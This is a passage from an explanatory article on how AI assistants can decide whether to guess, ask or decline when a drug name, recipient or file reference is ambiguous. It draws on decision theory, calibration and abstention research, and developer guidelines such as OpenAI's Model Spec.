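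Models can make the same mistake with other medical terms. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* reports that the experiment used 300 queries and that the inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Omar says a one-line warning in the prompt that the input might be wrong cut the errors dramatically.

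### Two names for one drug

Brand names pose the opposite problem, because two names that look nothing alike can refer to the same drug. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped brand and generic names in questions from two medical exams. This affected how well the models did, even though it shouldn't change the correct answer. The researchers found many of the exam questions in public training data, so one explanation may be that models memorised questions in their original wording without knowing the drugs well under both names.

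Even a model that knows both of a drug's names may not use that knowledge. *When helpfulness backfires* drew its test drugs from a list of 550, each with a brand name and a generic name, and found that models went along with requests that misrepresented how the names were related. For example, a user might ask for a leaflet telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol. A model might correctly say that these are the same drug if asked directly, yet still write the leaflet. An assistant that accepts a false premise so readily is also unlikely to question a wrong name.

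### Detecting misspellings

Developers can add a separate check for misspelled names. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to do this. They started with 69,824 names from RxNorm, an American drug vocabulary, and made misspellings by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. On names held back from training, the better model, BERTDrug, caught 95% of the misspellings, and 79% of the names it flagged were misspelled.

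Both models did worse on real records from American nursing homes, which contained errors such as "Zorfan" for Zofran. The researchers tested them on 1,922 names that hadn't appeared in training, of which 765 were misspelled. BERTDrug caught 71% of the misspellings, and CharBERTDrug, which reads names letter by letter, caught 78%. About 63% of the names each model flagged were misspelled. An ordinary spellchecker caught nearly all the misspellings, but it also flagged about 70% of the correct names because they weren't in its dictionary.

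False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use, where far fewer names are misspelled than in this sample. BERTDrug wrongly flagged about 28% of the correct unfamiliar names. If 10 in every 1,000 such names were misspelled, it would catch about 7 of the misspellings and wrongly flag about 273 correct names. Lu and colleagues warn that false alarms can prompt unnecessary corrections, which create new errors.

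Brand names were especially difficult. Every method the researchers tried, including the spellchecker, got the same 100 nursing-home drug names wrong, and 99 of those were correct names flagged as misspelled. Most were brand names, such as Veozah. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models struggle because brand names lack the regular endings of generic ones. Relying on familiar endings can therefore lead a model to accept fake drug names as well as flag real ones as misspelled.

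They also tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On most measures, it did worse than the specialised models for 2,000 RxNorm names but better for 200 nursing-home names, although it raised more false alarms. Current general models may well do better on both, since GPT-4o is now more than two years old.

Names also vary when spoken. *Polaris* (2024) describes a healthcare system in which one model talks to the patient while another lists every medicine mentioned. The developers trained the second model on simulated conversations that included misspellings and phonetic variants of drug names, so that it could recognise a mispronounced drug without detecting drugs that no one had mentioned.

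A spelling check can't detect a correctly spelled name for the wrong drug. "Hydralazine" passes even if the user needs hydroxyzine, and so does "penicillamine" in a transcript of someone who said "penicillin". Tests with invented drug names and random typing errors are useful, but they don't show how often a model confuses the pairs of real drug names on the safety lists.

### Correcting silently, correcting visibly or asking

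An assistant can respond to a garbled drug name in three ways. It can silently correct the name and answer. It can state the correction before answering, for example by starting with "I take you to mean simethicone, the medicine for trapped gas". Or it can ask which drug the user means.

An assistant can safely correct a misspelled drug name silently when only one real drug has a similar name and the rest of the message fits that drug. "Simethacone", one of the errors that Lu and colleagues found, is one letter away from simethicone, and no other well-known drug has a similar name. If the user also mentions bloating, the assistant can answer without asking which drug they mean.

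"Cyclosorine" could be cyclosporine with the "p" left out or cycloserine with an "o" in place of an "e". An assistant that silently assumed cyclosporine every time would usually be right, because that drug is far more common. But it would sometimes give someone who takes cycloserine for tuberculosis information about a drug that weakens their defences against infection, and they might not notice the mistake. If the user mentions a kidney transplant, the assistant can answer about cyclosporine and state the correction. If nothing in the message favours either drug, it should ask which one the user means.

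Before counting how many known names resemble the typed one, the assistant also needs to consider whether the name is correct as typed. A drug launched after a model's training ended can look like a misspelling of an older one, so a single close match may still be wrong. An up-to-date drug database can confirm whether the name exists. Without one, telling the user about the correction gives them a chance to say that the original name was right.

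A name like "dimicillin" may not be a misspelling of any real drug. Many real drugs end in "-cillin", but choosing one would repeat the mistake the models made in the experiments. The assistant can say that it doesn't know of a medicine with that name and ask the user to copy the exact wording from the label.

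## When to guess, ask or decline

An assistant that asks about every uncertain reference will waste its users' time, but if it never asks, it will eventually send something confidential to the wrong Alex. Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much trouble a question causes. Decision theorists multiply the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The best option is the one with the lowest total, called the expected loss.

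### Comparing a guess with a question

Let *p* be the probability that the user means the most likely candidate, *H* the harm from a wrong guess, and *c* the burden of a question. *H* and *c* share a unit, which could be money or minutes, but it is simplest to count the burden of one ordinary question as 1. The user may misread the question or tap the wrong button, so let *e* be the probability that the assistant still has the wrong referent after asking.

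A guess is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and then costs *H*:

expected cost of guessing = (1 − p)H

A question costs *c* every time, and the assistant still does the harm *H* if it ends up with the wrong referent:

expected cost of asking = c + eH

Asking is better when c + eH is less than (1 − p)H. Subtracting eH from both sides and dividing by H gives the rule:

ask when (1 − p) − e > c/H

The left side is how much the question reduces the chance of a mistake, and the right side is the burden of asking it divided by the harm from a mistake.

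Suppose an assistant is 98% sure which Alex the user means. Asking has a harm of 1, and even after asking, the assistant picks the wrong Alex one time in a thousand. Sending a lunch invitation to the wrong Alex is a small embarrassment, with a harm of 10. Sending the wrong Alex a list of people who are about to lose their jobs might have a harm of 1,000.

| | Lunch invitation (H = 10) | List of job losses (H = 1,000) |
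|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of guessing | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 |
| Expected cost of asking | 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.01 | 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2 |
| Better choice | guess | ask |
| Confidence above which guessing is better | 89.9% | 99.8% |

The assistant is equally confident in both cases, but it should send the lunch invitation and ask about the list of job losses. If a developer sets one confidence threshold for all requests, the assistant will ask too many questions about lunch, too few about job losses, or both. At 98% confidence, it should start asking instead of guessing when a wrong guess would do about 53 times as much harm as a question.

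By the same rule, some questions aren't worth asking, however little effort they take. If two drafts differ by a comma, *H* is close to zero, and so is the benefit of knowing which one the user meant. If the user can't tell the candidates apart either, *e* is about as large as 1 − *p*, so asking achieves nothing, however serious the harm.

### When one mistake is much worse than the other

So far a wrong guess has been equally harmful whichever candidate the user meant, but often the harm differs. Suppose a user says "put the pay review in the shared folder", and two folders fit. The whole department can open folder A, but only managers can open folder B. The assistant is 90% sure the user means A. If the user meant B, putting the file in A shows everyone their colleagues' salaries, which we'll score as a harm of 100. If the user meant A, putting the file in B leaves some people unable to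 find it until somebody moves it, a harm of 2.

expected cost of choosing A = 0.10 × 100 = 10

expected cost of choosing B = 0.90 × 2 = 1.8

If the assistant has to guess, it should choose B, even though the user probably meant A. A is the better guess only if the assistant is more than 98% sure of it (exactly, 100/102). A system that always picks the most likely candidate would choose A, which avoids a minor inconvenience but carries a one-in-ten chance of a serious leak.

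Asking is better still if the user is available. It carries a penalty of 1, and the same small chance of a remaining error brings the total to at most 1.1. But if the user is in a meeting and an interruption would carry a penalty of 3, the assistant should put the file in the managers' folder and tell the user where it is.

For some requests, no assumption is safe. If someone asks for a dose and could mean either of two drugs, the dose of each may be dangerous for a person taking the other. The assistant then needs an option other than assuming which drug the person means.

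### Declining, or answering for both

The same method works for any number of options. For each option, the assistant considers every candidate the user might mean, multiplies the candidate's probability by the cost of taking that option if the user does mean it, and adds up the results:

expected cost of option a = Σ P(r) × L(a, r)

Here P(r) is the probability that the user means candidate *r*, and L(a, r) is the cost of doing *a* in that case.

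Declining leaves the user without help. Answering for both candidates makes the reply longer, and the user may follow the wrong half. The table below gives these options invented but plausible penalties for a question about medicines. Declining has a penalty of 5. Reading a double answer has a penalty of 0.5, and the user normally follows the wrong half 0.4% of the time. In the last column, the bottle's label is so worn that the user can't be sure which drug they have, so a question or a double answer still leads to the wrong drug 1.5% of the time.

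| Option | Minor harm (H = 10) | Serious harm (H = 1,000) | Serious harm, worn label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | **0.2** | 20 | 20 |
| Answer for both | 0.54 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| Ask | 1.01 | **2** | 16 |
| Decline | 5 | 5 | **5** |

Declining is the best option only when the user can't supply the missing information. The estimate of 5 assumes that the user can get help elsewhere. A person who gets no answer may take the tablet anyway, so the assistant should say why it can't identify the drug and suggest showing the tablets to a pharmacist.

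Acting on both possible meanings is rarely appropriate, but it works when the action is a precaution. If a patient's record lists an allergy to penicillamine and somebody may have meant penicillin, avoiding both drugs until a clinician has checked often does little harm compared with a fatal reaction.

An assistant can also guess and state its assumption. This reduces the expected loss from guessing by the share of wrong guesses that the user notices in time. In the serious case, the user would have to catch more than 90% of them for this to be better than asking, because catching exactly 90% would reduce the expected loss from 20 to 2, the same as asking. For the lunch invitation, a stated assumption is almost no burden to the user and is a sensible habit.

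### Where the rule comes from

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied a similar choice in pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters, that could reject an input they weren't sure about. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold that depends on the relative harms of errors and rejections. In the notation above, a machine should reject when 1 − *p* exceeds the harm of a rejection divided by the harm of an error. This is the rule for asking with *e* set to zero, because Chow assigned rejections a fixed harm. Chow also pointed out that a stricter threshold prevents errors but also rejects some inputs that the machine would have read correctly.

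Horvitz (1999) applied this reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. One example was LookOut, a Microsoft system that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It used two thresholds instead of one, doing nothing when the probability was low, asking whether to help when it was in between, and going ahead when it was high. Horvitz's approach also accounts for offering help that the user doesn't want at all, a mistake that matters less in reference problems.

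A year later, Paek and Horvitz extended the approach to whole conversations in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*. As Khebour and Krishnaswamy summarise it, the system assigns a probability to each thing the user might intend, then acts or asks depending on which has the higher expected utility (the negative of expected cost). It updates the probabilities after each reply, so it can decide again every turn.

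Khebour and Krishnaswamy built a test from shopping dialogues in which the assistant has to work out which item a customer means. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. The penalty for asking is therefore 5% of the 2-point difference between right and wrong (c/H = 0.05). An assistant should ask unless it is at least 95% sure, provided that the reply will settle the matter, which one question may not do. With two equally likely jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one decisive question and then answering scores 0.9.

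Of the 782 ambiguous cases in their test set, one question was enough in 550, or 70%. Another 220 needed two or more, and the available questions couldn't settle the remaining 12. These figures are optimistic because the questioner already knows the answer and picks the most useful question each time, and the simulated customer always replies truthfully. A real assistant would more often be unsure after one question, and should then use its new estimate of *p* to decide whether to ask another or guess.

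Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a scoring rule for tests of language models that uses the same logic. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability *p* of being right therefore expects to score:

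p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gets the best score by answering only above the threshold. A threshold of 50% implies a penalty of 1 point, and 90% implies a penalty of 9. For 75%, the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. The rule for asking gives the same threshold if "I don't know" counts as giving up the 1 point for a correct answer, which makes *c* equal to 1. *H* is the gap between a correct answer and a mistake, 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*), or 1/(1 − *t*), so *c*/*H* is 1 − *t*. A harm of 1,000 corresponds to a threshold of 99.9% if abstaining leaves no risk of error.

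Ordinary test scoring is equivalent to a threshold of zero. A wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score, even when the guess is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers this way. Such tests also give no credit for asking for clarification.

They say a penalty should ideally match the real harm of a mistake, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that an arbitrary threshold still works as long as it appears in the instructions, since one model can then do well at every threshold. That is reasonable for a test, but in ordinary use nobody states a threshold when they ask about a tablet, so the assistant has to work out from the request how careful to be.

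Models have had trouble learning to follow even a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that most earlier training methods that reward abstention build in one fixed level of risk tolerance, and that an earlier attempt to train models on thresholds given in the prompt did not make their behaviour vary with the threshold. The paper presents a method for training a model to answer or abstain according to the threshold it is given.

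### Rough probabilities and misjudged harm

An assistant has to estimate *p*, for example from how often repeated readings of the same request agree, and it can't reliably tell 99.7% from 99.9%. Many requests don't require that precision. With a harm of 10, the assistant only needs to know whether it is more or less than about 90% sure, and if its estimate is slightly off, the loss is small.

When the stakes are high, an assistant that doubts its own estimate should lean towards asking, because overconfidence does much more harm than underconfidence. Suppose a wrong guess does 1,000 units of harm and a question does 2. If the assistant guesses because it believes it is 99.9% sure, but such guesses are right only 98% of the time, the expected harm is 20, which is 18 more than if it had asked. If it asks because it believes it is 98% sure, but a guess would have been right 99.9% of the time,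 the harm is 2, which is 1 more than if it had guessed.

A missing candidate is a bigger problem than an imprecise number. If the assistant considers only hydralazine for the person with the itch, the rule will lead it to answer no matter how harmful a wrong guess would be.

The assistant may also misjudge the harm. Nothing in "send Alex the notes" shows that the notes describe a colleague's illness. But the assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm either. At 98% confidence, it needs to judge whether a mistake would be more than about fifty times as bad as asking a question. It can look for signs of serious harm, such as an action that nobody can undo, a large payment, private information or a medicine. These signs can help even when a request seems routine. The phosphate order for Sidra Aliabase may have looked ordinary, but any drug order for a premature baby could cause serious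 harm.

Harm to other people counts too. If a confidential email goes to the wrong person, the people named in it may suffer more than the user who sent it.

### Could a tiny risk justify endless questions?

Expected-harm calculations give a lot of weight to unlikely disasters. Suppose someone argues that a misdirected lunch invitation has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off events that do a billion units of harm. That adds 1,000 units to the expected harm of a wrong guess, enough to make the assistant ask who the invitation is for. Someone could invent a similar story for almost any request. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes settle every decision.

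Under the rule, a question is worth asking only for the mistakes it prevents. After the first answer in the email example, the chance of error is down to 0.001. With a harm of 1,000, a second question would be worthwhile only if it reduced that chance by more than 0.001, which is impossible. With a harm of a million, a second check could be worthwhile, and people do make such checks before surgery. It should be a different kind of check, such as comparing the drug with the prescription, because a user who misread the first question may misread it again.

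Delay can also cause disasters. A parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets needs to be told immediately to call poison control, whichever tablets they were. The possibility of a far-fetched disaster is a reason to ask only if the assistant has evidence that the disaster is more likely after a guess than after a delay.

Asking often also makes each question less effective, because people start approving without reading. If this raises *e* from 0.001 to 0.015, the expected harm from asking about the list of job losses rises from 2 to 16, nearly as much as from guessing. An assistant that asks about every lunch invitation could create this habit by itself.

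An assistant using these replies still has to judge which harms are realistic. It should count a harm if it can explain how the mistake would cause that harm and has some evidence that this happens, as is clearly the case with wrong-drug errors.

### Impatient users

People also differ in how much a question bothers them. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) bases the decision to ask partly on how much the user values speed and ease over care, which affects *c*, and partly on whether the request has one dominant interpretation, which affects *p*.

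The assistant should therefore treat users differently, but mostly for requests of middling importance. Suppose sending a message to the wrong person would do 100 units of harm, and the assistant is 98% sure of the recipient. Guessing has an expected harm of 2. Asking has an expected harm of 1.1 for a patient user, for whom the question itself counts as 1, and 3.1 for a hurried user, for whom it counts as 3. The assistant should ask the patient user and guess for the hurried one. If the potential harm were 10, it should guess for both, and if it were 1,000, it should ask both.

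An assistant could learn these preferences from a setting or from the situation, since a question is more of a nuisance to someone who is driving. But a user who says "stop asking and just send things" can only accept risks on their own behalf. The assistant can then ask less about lunch, but it should still ask when a wrong guess could expose other people's medical records.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

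The simplest published rule is Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, the tenth of its guidelines for designers of AI products. Its example is an assistant that makes phone calls and isn't sure whom to call. Asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less trouble than calling the wrong person, which is the comparison between *c* and *H*. Microsoft advises designers to build systems that can calculate their uncertainty and offer a more limited service when it is high. For example, an assistant might show both Bills' numbers instead of dialling one. Microsoft also suggests asking about preferences early, which could make later requests less ambiguous.

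OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives much more detail. Under the October 2025 version, an assistant that can't tell what the user wants should give a robust answer or a safe guess if possible, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. When it acts for a user whose goals are unclear, it should be cautious and keep the expected harm from irreversible mistakes low. This is close to the expected-harm rule, with special weight on irreversible harm.

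The 2025 version also covers users who may have "mistyped or misremembered something". The assistant should lean towards asking before it takes any action that could have bad consequences. This would apply to ordering hydralazine for someone with an itch. It is less clear that it applies to stating the dose, since the assistant takes no action, although the user may act on the answer a minute later. The advice to make a safe guess and state assumptions still applies, but stating a dose can do as much harm as placing an order, so the duty to check should depend on the likely harm in both cases.

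OpenAI also warned against asking too often, because repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. For longer tasks, the assistant should agree on the limits with the user in advance. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant sends one message listing the flights, hotel area, budget and its assumption about non-stop flights. The user can then check several decisions at once, but has to read a longer message.

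OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to someone who wrongly believes that hydralazine treats itching. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes its new structure, built around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm.

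*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. On Mowshowitz's reading, the assistant should cover all the possibilities if a request is ambiguous, ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with users when they might later regret the request. OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may change little in practice. It suits users who want fewer interruptions, but the people affected by a misdirected email have no say in that choice.

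Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic also uses the document in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. When a reference is ambiguous, an outsider can more easily check whether an assistant followed a written rule about confirming high-stakes actions, but an assistant with good judgement may cope better with a harm that the rule's writers didn't foresee. Both approaches depend on the training having worked. OpenAI calls the Model Spec partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

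## Noticing that a reference is ambiguous

An assistant can know the dose, uses and side effects of both hydralazine and hydroxyzine without knowing which one a user means. Looking up more facts about the drugs won't help, because only the user has the missing information. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that even a "perfect model" can't resolve an ambiguous input.

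Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from gaps in a model's knowledge, and aleatoric when it would remain no matter how much the model knew. Ambiguous wording is a common source of aleatoric uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) recommends hedging or using tools when a model lacks knowledge, and asking or abstaining when the input is ambiguous. An assistant that mistakes ambiguity for missing knowledge may look up the dose of the wrong drug and become more confident in its answer.

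### Why a confident answer can be about the wrong thing

An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 200 answers with 90% confidence, about 180 of them are right. Selective answering means answering only when confidence is above a threshold, as in Chow's rule. This can work even if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

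Both ideas depend on what counts as a right answer. Suppose a model is 99% sure of the usual dose of hydralazine, but there is only a 30% chance that the user means hydralazine:

P(right for this user) = P(right referent) × P(right answer, given that referent) = 0.30 × 0.99 ≈ 0.30

A test that checks only the facts about hydralazine would find the 99% well calibrated and miss the problem.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how well common confidence measures work on ambiguous questions. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacked a key detail and couldn't be answered without clarification. They tried 16 measures on five models. Some measures used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, some used the agreement among repeated answers, and one used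 the model's own statement of its confidence.

The researchers scored each measure on how well it picked out bad responses, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They counted any response to an ambiguous question as bad if it didn't ask for clarification. The best measure scored 0.64 on clear questions alone, but none scored above 0.45 once ambiguous questions were mixed in. The models tended to stick to one interpretation, so their answers looked confident and consistent. In the example they plot, measured uncertainty was lower for ambiguous questions than for clear questions the model got wrong.

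Questions with several right answers caused the opposite problem. A model asked to name a desert animal might say "camel" once and "lizard" the next time, which looks like uncertainty even though both answers are right. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever its answers varied would ask about desert animals but not about which of the two Alexes the user meant. Goloburda and colleagues didn't test models that reason before answering, which might consider more interpretations.

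*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a separate measure of ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested.

### Questions that shouldn't get a direct answer

A question can also rest on a mistake, as in "How much hydralazine should I take for itching?" *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes whether an answer is correct from whether the question can be answered at all. The study used five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than leading models.

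Wagner compared two ways of detecting unanswerable questions. One used the model's confidence in its answer, and the other used its hidden state, the numbers inside the model after it has read the question. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

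On SelfAware, a benchmark that includes questions with no definite answer, confidence scored 0.54 to 0.67 and the hidden state 0.97 to 0.99. But a simple program using only the question's words scored 0.87, because the unanswerable questions use different vocabulary. CREPE is a fairer test. It uses real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which contain a false assumption. The hidden state scored 0.69 to 0.73 on it and confidence 0.50 to 0.58, so the models were about as confident whether or not the question contained a false assumption.

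When told to look for false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of the questions that contained one, but also 57% of those that didn't. When Wagner used the model's hidden state to choose which questions got the instruction, those rates fell to 42% and 14%. An assistant told to check whether each drug suits its purpose might similarly question correct prescriptions.

Wagner also tried having a model answer only when both signals were high enough. Under the same limits on errors, Llama answered 12 of the 16 test questions that it could get right, compared with 5 when it used confidence alone. With a trained combination of the two signals, it answered 13. These samples are small, and neither SelfAware nor CREPE was designed to test ambiguous names. Su and Cardie mention two benchmarks, CoCoNot and AbstentionBench, that include underspecified questions and test whether models withhold an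 answer.

### Sampling what the user might mean

A model's answers can agree even when the question is ambiguous, so another approach is to compare the question's possible meanings. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) did this indirectly, by generating several clarified versions of a question and measuring how much the model's answers to them differed.

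IntentSim, the method that Zhang and Choi developed, simulates the user instead:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The system calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the replies are spread.

If *p* is the share of replies in each group, then:

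entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

In one of their examples, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. The simulated user meant awards won in 80% of replies and nominations in 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.72, where complete agreement gives 0 and an even split between two meanings gives 1. For "There, on the trunk", the simulated user meant part of a car in 60% of replies and a storage chest in 40%, for an entropy of 0.97.

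The early results were modest. With GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, IntentSim predicted which responses would improve after clarification with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.63. When the system could ask about only 10% of the inputs, it achieved 6% to 24% of the improvement available from asking about all of them, compared with the 10% that choosing inputs at random would achieve.

In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried IntentSim with a much newer model, GPT-5.4, and found that it made little difference. With IntentSim, 29.6% of conversations about ambiguous trivia questions had no wrong assumptions or unnecessary questions, compared with 31.8% without it.

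Nahum and colleagues also argue for comparing meanings directly. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could mean tallest by highest occupied floor or by highest tip. Both may lead to the same building, so comparing answers would miss the ambiguity, which could matter if the user then asks how tall it is. A model may also answer two equivalent questions differently because the wording changed. Their method lists the possible interpretations, merges duplicates and calculates the entropy without answering the question. Across three benchmarks, its average AUROC for detecting ambiguous inputs was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that generated answers, and it produced between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much text. It is still not accurate enough to rely on alone.

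Sampling often misses rare meanings. If there is a 2% chance that the user means the other Alex, and the simulated replies match that probability, all ten will pick the likelier Alex 82% of the time. Even an exact 98/2 split has an entropy of only 0.14, which looks safe. Under the expected-harm rule, a 2% chance is enough to justify asking before sending a list of job losses, so the assistant needs the probability itself as well as a measure of spread.

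### Comparing the best match with the runner-up

A simpler test scores each candidate and accepts the best one only if its score is high enough and beats the next by enough. The table shows how this could work for drug names. The score is 1 minus (the number of letters that need changing divided by the length of the longer name). The system accepts a match that scores at least 0.80 and leads by at least 0.10. These thresholds and the short candidate list are only illustrative.

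| User types | Best match | Runner-up | Lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amoxicilin | amoxicillin, 0.91 | ampicillin, 0.70 | 0.21 | accept |
| cyclosorine | cyclosporine, 0.92 | cycloserine, 0.91 | 0.01 | ask |
| dimicillin | penicillin, 0.70 | ampicillin, 0.70 | 0 | say that no drug matches |
| hydralazine | hydralazine, 1.00 | hydroxyzine, 0.73 | 0.27 | accept |

The minimum score stops the system from matching an invented name to whichever real drug is closest. The minimum lead catches names that fit two drugs almost equally well. If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, the minimum lead adds little, because a candidate with a probability of 0.90 is always at least 0.80 ahead. An agent can require a match to pass the same two tests before it acts.

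In the last row, the system accepts hydralazine even if the user needs hydroxyzine, because the score measures only spelling. The user's reason for taking the drug can reveal the mistake.

### How "for itching" changes the probabilities

Bayes' rule is a way to update probabilities when new evidence arrives. The assistant multiplies each candidate's earlier probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that candidate is the right one. It then divides each result by the total so the new probabilities add up to 1.

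Suppose, using invented figures, that 98% of people who type "hydralazine" mean that drug and 2% mean hydroxyzine. Suppose also that 30% of those who mean hydroxyzine say it is for itching, but only 0.1% of those who mean hydralazine do, perhaps because they were given the wrong bottle.

| | Hydralazine | Hydroxyzine |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the name alone | 98% | 2% |
| Chance that the user says "for itching" | 0.1% | 30% |
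| The two multiplied | 0.00098 | 0.00600 |
| Probability after "for itching" | 14% | 86% |

Two words are enough to make hydroxyzine the more likely drug, even though the user typed "hydralazine". But there is still a 14% chance that the user has hydralazine, which is far too high for the assistant to give a dose without asking.

The result depends heavily on the estimates. If 1% of the people who mean hydralazine said it was for itching, instead of 0.1%, the probability that the user meant hydroxyzine would be only 38%. The word "itching" would also be much weaker evidence of a mistake if the user asked "Does hydralazine cause itching?", because that is a reasonable question about a side effect.

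A developer could estimate these chances from prescription records that include diagnoses. A language model can also judge how plausible each meaning is, though its estimates may be rough. When Nahum and colleagues added such judgments to their method, detection improved in six of eight comparisons and got worse in two, both involving questions about images.

### Prediction sets

A system can keep every reasonably likely candidate instead of choosing one. A technique called conformal prediction uses past examples to decide which candidates to keep, so that the resulting prediction set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time.

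den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, used prediction sets to decide when a chatbot should ask what a customer wants. To apply their basic method to drug names, a developer might collect 99 past requests for which the right drug is known. For each request, the system calculates 1 minus the probability it gave to the right drug, so a high number means it did badly. It then sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest. For 95% coverage, the cutoff is the 95th number, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that number is 0.93, the system keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 0.07.

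With that cutoff, "hydralazine" alone leaves one candidate, because hydroxyzine has a probability of only 2%. If the user adds "for itching", the probabilities become 86% and 14%, so both drugs are candidates and the assistant asks which one the user means.

If one candidate remains, the chatbot proceeds. If a few remain, it asks a question that names them. If there are too many, it asks the customer to rephrase or hands the conversation to a person. The researchers advise a limit of no more than seven options. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide whether an image search should return a result or ask a question.

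*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members is more likely. An assistant should therefore also keep the probabilities, since it may need them to weigh the harm of a wrong guess.

The 95% also applies only if new requests resemble the past examples, and because it is an average, it can hide repeated failures on rare candidates. At the Illinois hospital where doctors ordered cyclosporine about 1,100 times as often as cycloserine, a system that always offered only cyclosporine would be right for more than 99.9% of orders for the two drugs, but wrong every time a doctor wanted cycloserine. Developers could address this by setting separate cutoffs for different groups, as the image-search system does for different types of query, but they may struggle to find enough examples for rare drugs.

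### When the right candidate is missing

All of these methods can fail if the assistant never considers what the user actually means. If none of the simulated users in IntentSim means hydroxyzine, the entropy can be zero. If hydroxyzine isn't on the list of candidates, hydralazine has no close rival and the prediction set contains only hydralazine. Under Bayes' rule, a candidate that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the user says.

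Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their method may miss relevant interpretations, and that methods that compare answers have the same weakness. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) also warns that results suffer when a simulated user misses plausible options. Dutta and colleagues describe one pattern in such omissions, the "default entity trap", in which models favour the most prominent interpretation, such as the American version of something over the British one, or a film over a radio programme.

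An assistant can find the missing candidates in other sources. It could check every drug name against the published lists of confused pairs, which would add hydroxyzine as a candidate whenever someone types "hydralazine". For people and files, it could search the whole contact list or folder instead of stopping at the first match.

The assistant can also reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose it has never heard of hydroxyzine, and gives hydralazine 98% and "something else" 2%. If 1% of the people who mean some other drug say it is for itching, the same calculation raises "something else" from 2% to 17%. The assistant still can't name the right drug, but it has good reason to ask what the label says.

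### How often models notice and ask

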